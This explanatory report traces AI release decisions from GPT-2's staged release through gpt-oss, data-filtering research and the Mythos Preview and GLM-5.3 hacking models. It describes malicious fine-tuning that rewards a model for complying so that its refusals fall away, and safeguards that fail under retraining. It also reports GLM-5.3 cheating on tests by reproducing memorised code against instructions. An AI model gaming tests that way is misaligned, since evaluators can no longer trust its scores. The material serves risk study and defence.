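In Cornell's first study, GPT-2 continued a real *New York Times* story from its opening paragraphs. The researchers chose the three or four most readable of each model's 20 attempts and showed them to readers. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for the newspaper's own. In the November report, the figures were about 66% for the 355-million-parameter model and about 75% for the two larger ones, a rate statistically similar to that for the real articles.

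A person had thrown out the bad attempts, which made the models look better, though a real propagandist would do the same. A second study used software to screen out obvious failures instead. Readers gave the three models average scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from smallest to largest. Some readers noticed factual errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

OpenAI took the small gap between the last two scores as a reason to release the largest model. This is an argument from marginal risk, but the baseline was a model that OpenAI itself had released three months earlier. The increase was 0.19 points over that model and 0.84 over the one released in May. A developer who always compares the next model with its own last one can justify a long series of small steps without asking whether the total increase in risk is acceptable.

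### How well detectors worked

OpenAI's simple detector from May classified texts as written by GPT-2 or a person, a task on which guessing would be right half the time. It was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. Its accuracy rose to 97% and 93% when GPT-2 chose only from the 40 most likely words at each step, which makes its writing more predictable. The November detector reached about 95% on the largest model, but it needed roughly 70 words of text to get past 90%, more than most social media posts contain.

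OpenAI said in August that a working detector would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but wrongly flags 49,500 written by people, so about five out of six flagged posts are human-written. At 99.9%, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

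A weaker detector can still help expose a propaganda campaign. Middlebury's researchers trained GPT-2 further on writing by white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists, and the resulting models produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. An existing detector missed most of this propaganda but almost never flagged human writing. If it flagged even one or two posts in a hundred from a group of accounts, an investigator would have reason to look more closely.

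OpenAI published its detector, though it acknowledged that attackers could use it to test their text before posting. It also expected websites to rely heavily on other clues, such as how quickly an account posts and how many accounts share an internet address. These clues work equally well against human trolls, and using them doesn't require GPT-2's weights.

### The objections

Some critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Shevlane and Dafoe record how one of them, Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, changed his argument. He at first objected to the delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. Later that year, when his team published a model called CTRL in full, he accepted that they did carry dangers but argued that this made openness more important, because researchers needed the tools to guard against misuse. This position is defensible, but it suggests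 that his support for openness did not depend on how dangerous he thought the models were.

Others questioned OpenAI's motives. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, report that the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. The announcement brought OpenAI a great deal of attention, but a sincere warning would have done so too. The nine months of legal agreements and detection research make a publicity stunt seem less likely.

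Academic researchers had a stronger complaint. Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, pointed out that OpenAI had let journalists try its most capable model while researchers working on defences initially got only a weaker one. OpenAI's later partnerships helped four universities, but everyone else had to wait or pay to train their own model.

### Two students copy the model

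The most practical objection was that others could copy GPT-2. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. They had tried several times, without success, to get details from OpenAI's researchers. They adapted code that Zellers's team had published and rebuilt the training data by collecting pages linked on Reddit. On most standard tests, their model predicted text about as well as the original.

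In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of replicating GPT-2 at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied through a programme for researchers. They concluded that withholding the model offered no protection because so many people could replicate it, and that defenders needed it.

They showed that copying GPT-2 did not require a large laboratory or rare expertise. But they had two professors as co-authors, free computing, and another team's code, which had not existed in February. A spammer would have had to pay $50,000 for computing or find a similar sponsor, while an intelligence agency could easily have afforded it. Withholding the weights therefore somewhat hindered attackers with little money for about six months, but probably did not hinder the richest ones. By then, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had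 trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had also set out to copy the model, using the same Google programme. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he announced that he would release his version on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to other researchers, he decided against it. His case shows that persuasion can restrain someone who has no obligation to a laboratory, but this achieves little if even one other person disagrees, as the Brown students' release showed a few weeks later.

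OpenAI still waited until November. It said that larger models had come out since August, but that it had kept to its plan to give others a complete example of a staged release.

Reproducing GPT-2 has since become much cheaper. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, did it in 24 hours for $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. In January 2026 he matched GPT-2 in three hours for about $73, according to a post quoted in gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026). The students' dataset outlasted their model, and Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported nearly 500,000 downloads a month.

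### The Grover team's choice

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built a model, Grover, to write disinformation, the use OpenAI feared. Given a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", Grover wrote the article. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, they reported that readers trusted its articles more than disinformation written by people. They also found that Grover was the best detector of its own writing, with 92% accuracy compared with 73% for the best alternative. They argued that defenders therefore needed to have the model.

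In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers added that the danger was still small because propaganda has to stay on message, and Grover needed a lot of human guidance to do that. Anyone serious could train a larger model, since the largest Grover had cost only $35,000 to train.

The two teams behaved more alike than their arguments suggest. Zellers's team published the smaller models but at first gave the largest only to researchers who applied, and it had approved more than 30 groups by the time he wrote. He disliked this arrangement because checking applicants took time and his team had made up the rules alone. The team released the largest model to everyone several months later.

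OpenAI's November results weakened the case for releasing a text generator so that defenders can detect its output. Its best detector was built on RoBERTa, a model not designed to write text, and worked better than a detector of the same size built on GPT-2. Defenders did need samples of GPT-2's writing to train a detector, but OpenAI had published about 250,000 for each model and setting in May. Such samples provide much of what defenders need and are of very little use to spammers. They are not enough when attackers retrain the model on their own material, because its output then differs from the samples. When OpenAI retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of its simple detector dropped to 76%.

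### A flaw with no vendor

Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that both sides were borrowing ideas from software security. OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the software researchers' term for telling a vendor about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics replied that secrecy is a poor defence and that defenders must study attacks. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month, so a delay of several months was too long.

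The comparison with software fails mainly because GPT-2 had no patch to mark the end of the wait. People could use the model to exploit readers' habit of trusting a well-written article, and nobody could patch that habit. OpenAI hoped readers would become more sceptical, but nobody could say when they had become sceptical enough, and people who distrust everything they read also distrust what is true. There was therefore no more reason to wait nine months than one or twenty. Gokaslan's one-month period also assumed a patch, so it had no better basis.

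Social media companies came closest to being vendors, because they could remove fake accounts for everyone at once. They employed their own AI researchers, so they hardly needed OpenAI to tell them that such models were possible. Private early access to the weights might still have helped them test their defences, but none of the four partners OpenAI announced was a social media company.

### What researchers thought people should share

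In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey ran in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest GPT-2 model. About 84% said researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said they must always share the trained model.

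Respondents rated whether researchers should share each part of their work, on a scale where 3 means they should feel encouraged to share it and 5 means they must. The average ratings were 4.63 for results, 3.74 for code, 3.54 for training data and 3.46 for trained models. For trained models, respondents with first degrees from Asia averaged 4.04, compared with 3.16 for those with first degrees from North America, although only 45 and 34 people, respectively, answered that question. Overall, 59% agreed that institutions should hold a serious discussion before publishing work that might do harm.

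OpenAI had published its methods and results but withheld the model, most of the data and the training code, which were the things researchers felt least strongly about. The angry reaction in February was probably not typical of the field. Still, only 17% of the people invited took part, and someone who thinks sharing a model should be optional may still object to OpenAI's reasons for not sharing one.

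### Whether the fear was wrong

By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2. This could mean that easily produced false text was never much of a danger, or that GPT-2's output was too poor to be useful to propagandists. The staged release is a less likely explanation, because no defence developed during its nine months was strong enough to stop anyone.

Later models help to separate the two explanations. In 2020, people judging whether news articles were written by humans or by GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. In 2025, researchers at Clemson University studied a propaganda website with ties to Russia that had started using such tools. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found them as persuasive as its earlier ones. This is close to what OpenAI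 had predicted in 2019, and it suggests that GPT-2 was indeed too weak.

But easily generated text has not brought propagandists large audiences. OpenAI's reports in 2025 described covert groups, some apparently in China, Russia and Iran, that used ChatGPT to write posts and comments. Most of these groups attracted few real readers. Producing plausible text was only one of several obstacles, and a new account with no followers still struggles to reach people, however well written its posts are. These reports cover only the operations that OpenAI caught on its own service. In February 2026 the company described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead with other tools.

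So OpenAI was roughly right about what people would do with language models, but it expected this too soon and was probably wrong about how much it would matter on its own. Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later co-founded Anthropic, drew a lesson from it in a passage quoted by Willison (2024). He warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, because their timing and severity are so hard to predict.

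Whittlestone and Ovadya identified a better defence of the decision, which doesn't depend on GPT-2 having been dangerous. If much more harmful models were coming soon, it made sense to practise on a fairly harmless one. But a warning that seemed exaggerated also gave people a reason to discount the next one.

### What staged release left behind

Several teams soon copied parts of OpenAI's method. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator, and Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, withheld some of its own models. OpenAI also published a model card with GPT-2. Model cards, which other researchers had proposed, are short documents on a model's uses and limits.

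*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access during a staged release. Outside testers might otherwise soften their findings for fear of losing access. OpenAI's agreement, for example, let it end a partnership with 30 days' notice.

A stage can also end before the developer intends. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

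OpenAI changed course with GPT-3, which it offered in 2020 only as a hosted service, so it no longer had to search forums for hints of misuse. OpenAI later said that this approach had let it measure and reduce harm better than a hands-off one would have. It did not publish the weights of another general language model until gpt-oss in August 2025.

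## gpt-oss and testing a model before its weights are published

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger model nearly matched o4-mini, one of the company's hosted models, on most reasoning tests, and it runs on a single data-centre processor. The smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. A hospital could use either without sending patients' records to another company. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) suggests that open models could be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost are important.

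OpenAI had trained both models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights could train the refusals away. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused, which can reveal little about what a model could do once retrained. On one OpenAI test of written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while a version that OpenAI had retrained to comply scored higher than human experts.

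### Building the worst version first

OpenAI therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before publishing its weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this malicious fine-tuning (fine-tuning means training a finished model further). They assumed an attacker with machine-learning skills, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Few criminals have these resources, and if this attacker could not make gpt-oss dangerous enough, weaker ones presumably could not either.

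The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Rewarding the model for complying with dangerous requests reduced refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. For biology, the team also trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions. Some of these questions were about laboratory procedures in which o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted mistakes. For cybersecurity, the team used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text.

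OpenAI kept the retrained models private and published only an outline of the training. The team thought the benefit of explaining its method outweighed the little an attacker could learn from such a general description.

### The thresholds and the scores

Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. None of OpenAI's tests measured this directly. The company compared the models' scores with those of scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience.

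| Biology test | What it asks | Experts' score | How the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | All below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain failures in procedures that are not online | 36.4% | All below |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions that only people in the field could normally answer | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | All between the two |
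| Long-form questions | Describe stages of making a biological weapon | About 20% | Retrained gpt-oss above |

A nearly finished version of the retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 on three of these tests and one point better on tacit knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) instead reports gpt-oss as 1.2 points behind o3 on the tacit knowledge test. These differences are too small to matter, and the two models were about level on that test.

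OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and its Safety Advisory Group reached the same verdict on the retrained gpt-oss. But o3 was close to the High threshold, and in July 2025 the company had started treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High. The retrained gpt-oss was only slightly weaker than o3, which left little room for error. Wallace and colleagues admit that they may have underestimated what an attacker could do, because their training data was limited and their supporting software was simple. An attacker might also restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

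Extra training hardly improved the model's performance on the cybersecurity tasks, which it had never refused even before that training. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network break-ins unaided. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws in private could tolerate that many failures, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network could not.

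OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from China. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the retrained version scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than DeepSeek R1, the strongest open rival when SecureBio began testing. After two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out, OpenAI tested them itself and found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss in biology. It concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance them. If anything, the comparisons overstated what gpt-oss added, since OpenAI had not given the rivals the same malicious training.

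### What the reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its method. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. Some of these changed the tests. For example, OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench, which uses procedures that experts had written from their own laboratory work, so that a model could not have seen the answers online.

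The review was narrow. METR (2025) says that OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and that nobody asked METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to send its account to OpenAI for approval. It says these conditions did not alter its conclusions, though it removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

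METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI did not tell it what the thresholds for High capability were or why it had chosen them, though OpenAI said it had fixed them in advance. This mattered because o3 had beaten the experts' score on three of the four biology tests OpenAI used before adding the new one. The exception was ProtocolQA, so the verdict that o3 was below High seems to have relied heavily on that test. One outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that no other test measured the same skill. That is a reasonable answer, but outsiders who don't know the thresholds cannot tell how far below them gpt-oss was.

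### Marginal risk

OpenAI said that it put more emphasis than in earlier releases on what gpt-oss would add to existing tools, because the company could do little once the weights were public. This reasoning is incomplete, because an irreversible release is also a reason to care about the model's total danger. Its maker cannot respond if someone later finds a better way to misuse it.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) provides the framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models. An analyst first names a specific threat and who would carry it out, then describes how serious it is without open models and which defences already exist. The analyst then looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the conclusion. A model that only repeats what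 an attacker could read on Wikipedia adds little risk, even if the subject is frightening.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found that six were incomplete. They also found that the risk added by open models depends on the threat. Open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the models too. They added considerable risk in fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt an open image generator to a particular victim and the software was already too widespread to withdraw. The conclusion about software flaws depends heavily on its date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no criminals who had successfully used open models to find such flaws, and models have since become much better at finding them.

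The paper acknowledges that its method is not a complete guide to release decisions. The method does not weigh risks against benefits, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

The method's most serious weakness, as with GPT-2, is that small steps add up, and the problem gets worse when many developers use the method. Suppose experts agree that a model scoring 60 on some test would be too dangerous to publish, and the best public model scores 40. Each developer may publish a model that scores up to 3 points more than the best public one. The first new model scores 43, the second 46, and the seventh 61. Every developer has followed the rule and can truthfully say that its own model added little. If five developers each publish two models a year, the score passes 60 in less than nine months.

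The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares a gradual build-up of risk to a frog failing to notice the water slowly heating, and recommends setting a fixed limit on tolerable risk before measuring small additions to it. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning about a series of open releases. In the example, a limit of 55 would let the fifth developer publish but not the sixth. The limit has to be absolute because marginal risk depends on which rival models are already available. The marginal risk of gpt-oss fell when Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 came out, although its own abilities had not changed.

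Developers can reasonably reply that if an equally capable model is already available, withholding the new one leads attackers to download the old one, while honest users lose whatever the new one does better. This argument is stronger than the excuse that someone else will publish anyway, because it relies on a release that has already happened. A sixth developer that held back at 58 would achieve very little if a competitor had ignored the limit and published at 60.

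But equal scores do not make two models equally useful to an attacker. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger than gpt-oss-120b and normally need a group of expensive processors, whereas gpt-oss-120b needs only one. Wallace and colleagues list ease of running and retraining a model among the factors they did not measure. The reply also does not justify a release that puts one developer ahead of everyone else, even by 3 points, and a series of such releases is what takes open models past the limit.

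### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers could avoid some of this dilemma if they could publish models that were hard to make dangerous. OpenAI filtered harmful material from the training data for gpt-oss, especially on biological weapons, and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. This seems to have achieved little, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained without the same cut. A model can probably learn most of a subject from half the usual material.

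In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University tested a much more thorough filter. They first searched the training documents for a list of suspicious terms, and kept the roughly 92% of the main collection that contained fewer than two of them. The strictest version of the filter removed the rest. In a milder version, a small AI model checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

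They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. To measure dangerous knowledge, they used a public set of biology questions related to weapons but harmless in themselves. One is about mutations seen when H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, the subject of the disputed papers of 2012. A model could get 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right by always picking the longest answer, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also tested its own models without showing them the options together. On this second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

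The filtered models also resisted retraining through 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biology text related to weapons. Most earlier safeguards, which developers had added to finished models, failed within a few hundred steps of further training. One stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles.

That attack took about 17 hours on two processors. At an assumed rent of $4 an hour for each, it would cost about $140, a tiny fraction of the budget OpenAI had imagined for its attacker. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 10,000 training steps can easily run more, but they think collecting good training material would be harder. The harmless stand-in they used, together with its test questions, had cost its makers over $200,000 to produce. In line with this view, they published their models and code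 but withheld the documents they had filtered out.

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing facts. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. The models could still use information supplied to them, so connecting one to a search engine would restore some of what the filter had removed. Another safeguard, called circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, and it stopped models from using the summaries. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the summaries.

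How much this matters depends on what the attacker needs to solve. An attacker who can find a short passage containing the answer hardly needs a model. A model is more useful for a problem that no single document solves, such as working out why an experiment failed. The study does not show how well a filtered model would do on such problems. Its models were also small and much weaker than gpt-oss, and they answered questions rather than carrying out long tasks.

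*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), one of several improvements reported that year, combined filtering with training that actively pushed a model away from an unwanted subject. At regular intervals, the training adjusted the weights to make the unwanted text less likely, the reverse of what training normally does. The experiments used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. To make a model with a billion parameters as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as for a model protected by filtering alone. Medical text is plentiful, but if text on a truly dangerous subject is scarce, finding 20 times as much could be more of an obstacle than the cost of computing.

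*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) addresses the problem that filtering also removes knowledge useful to honest biologists. It suggests that a company hosting a model could give the public a filtered version and trusted users the full one. A developer of open models could similarly publish the filtered weights and keep the full model on its own servers.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering training data one of the most durable defences available, but warns that researchers still do not know which training material produces which abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists realistic tests of tampering as an unsolved problem. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker, with specialist data and a million dollars, could probably undo the filtering through further training, as has already happened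 with protein models.

### From test scores to the laboratory

OpenAI and *Deep Ignorance* both judged biological danger by models' written answers. By early 2025, according to METR (2026), o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Such tests do not measure whether a beginner could use the answers to do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, working with a harmless virus used in gene therapy. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own supplies from a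 list that included useless ones. Half could use the internet without AI, and the other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, with the safety filters switched off.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. This is good evidence that high test scores had overstated how much mid-2025 models could help a beginner. It is also mildly reassuring about gpt-oss, since o3 did at least as well as gpt-oss on most of OpenAI's biology tests. OpenAI could not have used the result in its decision, because the trial was still running when OpenAI published the weights.

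The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people in either group succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Other measurements suggest some benefit. About 69% of the AI group kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success slightly less likely, made no difference, or more than doubled the chance of it.

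The participants may also have got less out of the models than they could have. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Novices did much better with AI in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested them on written questions and computer tasks. But even on written questions, people using a model can do worse than the model alone. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores on a test of virology troubleshooting: 22% for experts, 28% for novices with AI, and 55% to 61% for the latest models alone. The novices may have had older models, but they probably also rejected or misunderstood some correct answers.

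Better models would help novices if the main obstacle was bad advice, but not much if it was manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that wrong advice had been common. For instance, the mid-2025 models recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to join them, while models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Hong's trial therefore cannot establish how much a current model would help, and Hong and colleagues warned against using it as a worst-case estimate.

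Even a clear success in the laboratory would not lead directly to harm, because the trial supplied the equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This is an informed guess, but it gives developers some idea of how much such a result would raise the risk.

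A trial of this kind takes months, and a developer that publishes the weights first cannot use the results to decide whether to release them. It could instead offer the model as a hosted service during the trial and publish the weights only if the result is acceptable. This would be a staged release like GPT-2's, but with a definite test at the end. The drawback is that a competitor might publish an equally capable model before the trial is over.

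## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

In 2026 two developers with models of similar hacking ability made nearly opposite release decisions less than five months apart. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to organisations it trusted to defend important software. In August the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 and then published its weights. The short gap between the releases makes it possible to work out roughly how much time the restriction gave defenders and what they did with it.

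### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its hacking ability to its skill at writing code. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model could also write exploits, programs that use a flaw to carry out an attack.

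Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why the company restricted access. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and thought some might not be committed to deploying them safely. It wanted defenders to find and fix as many flaws as possible before then. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

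Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It first wanted filters that could block the most dangerous output, and intended to try them on a less capable model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it still published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling. For many of the unpatched flaws, it published only a hash of the details, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone check later that Anthropic knew of it in April.

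In June, Anthropic released a later model with cybersecurity filters, Claude Fable 5, to the public. In October, it expanded its programme for security professionals to three levels of access, which they can apply for, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights it had published in June, so all the improvement came from further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that this training included practice at finding vulnerabilities, so Z.ai intended some of the improvement, even if its size was a surprise.

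The further training more than doubled the model's scores on exploit-writing tests. By contrast, when OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking challenges before publishing it, the model hardly improved. Anyone with GLM-5.2's weights could in principle have attempted what Z.ai did, though few had its computing power or training tasks. A test of GLM-5.2 as it stood in June would therefore have underestimated what its release made possible.

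Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Customers could meanwhile use the model through the company's own service. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai initially limited the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to selected partners and verified users. Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, three days ahead of schedule, according to noze's analysis *GLM-5.3*.

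The company's main argument for publishing was that defenders need the same tools as attackers. It wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield", and it offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

Z.ai's own figures are a reason to think it published too soon. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the company and Chinese security teams had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. When Z.ai announced the model, 53 of these were public, and it was keeping the rest secret while it notified the projects. Eleven days later, it gave everyone a model that could help find them. Some projects may have quietly fixed their flaws by then, but it is very unlikely that most had. Even under the 30-day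 deadline that Google's Project Zero plans for 2028, a vendor will have more than twice as long to fix a single flaw.

The licence also requires some companies to pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. This applies to a company that sells access to models it hosts and whose group has revenue of more than $10 billion over twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review involves. A very large host could give millions of people access to the model, so checking its safeguards makes some sense. But the requirement does not affect a criminal gang running the model on rented computers, and it does not apply to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version that Z.ai published under a standard licence. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times, compared with about 94,000 for the full model.

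### How the two models compare

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues published the main comparison in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that open-weight models are dangerous. Their results are detailed enough to check against those of other testers, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models.

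| Tester | What the test measured | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Working exploits for known flaws in Chrome, in 410 attempts | 50 (12%) | Mythos Preview: 56 (14%) |
| Anthropic | Full control of a program, in 100 randomly chosen tasks | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Z.ai | Average progress towards an exploit for the Chrome flaws | 54.4% | Claude Fable 5: 78.0% |
| Irregular | Simulated attacks with several stages, completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a slightly different test |
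| CAISI | Combined score on several cybersecurity tests | About four months behind | Leading US models |

The first and third rows come from the same benchmark, ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of Chrome that runs the code on web pages. Anthropic counted only finished exploits, while Z.ai gave credit for each step toward one. GLM-5.3 often gets partway to an exploit but completes one much less often.

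The gap between 50 and 56 successes is too small to show that Mythos Preview was better, but the results don't prove that the models were equal either. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, so the 410 attempts were probably ten per task. The 50 successes could then have come from as few as five tasks, which would be weak evidence of how the models compare on other software. On Anthropic's second test, the models differed by only two tasks in a hundred. Two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had solved none of these tasks, which is better evidence of a real jump in ability.

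Testing models on known flaws also makes it hard to tell skill from memory. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 reproduced memorised code when Irregular had told it not to. This can inflate scores on tests of finding vulnerabilities. Z.ai restricted the model's internet access in its own tests to prevent cheating, but that does not remove what a model learned in training.

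Anthropic's experiments with unknown flaws avoid most of this problem. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes one in which GLM-5.3 worked for about a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several new flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. The model can therefore do more than repeat old attacks. But an expert was in charge of these sessions, so the results do not show what a beginner could achieve.

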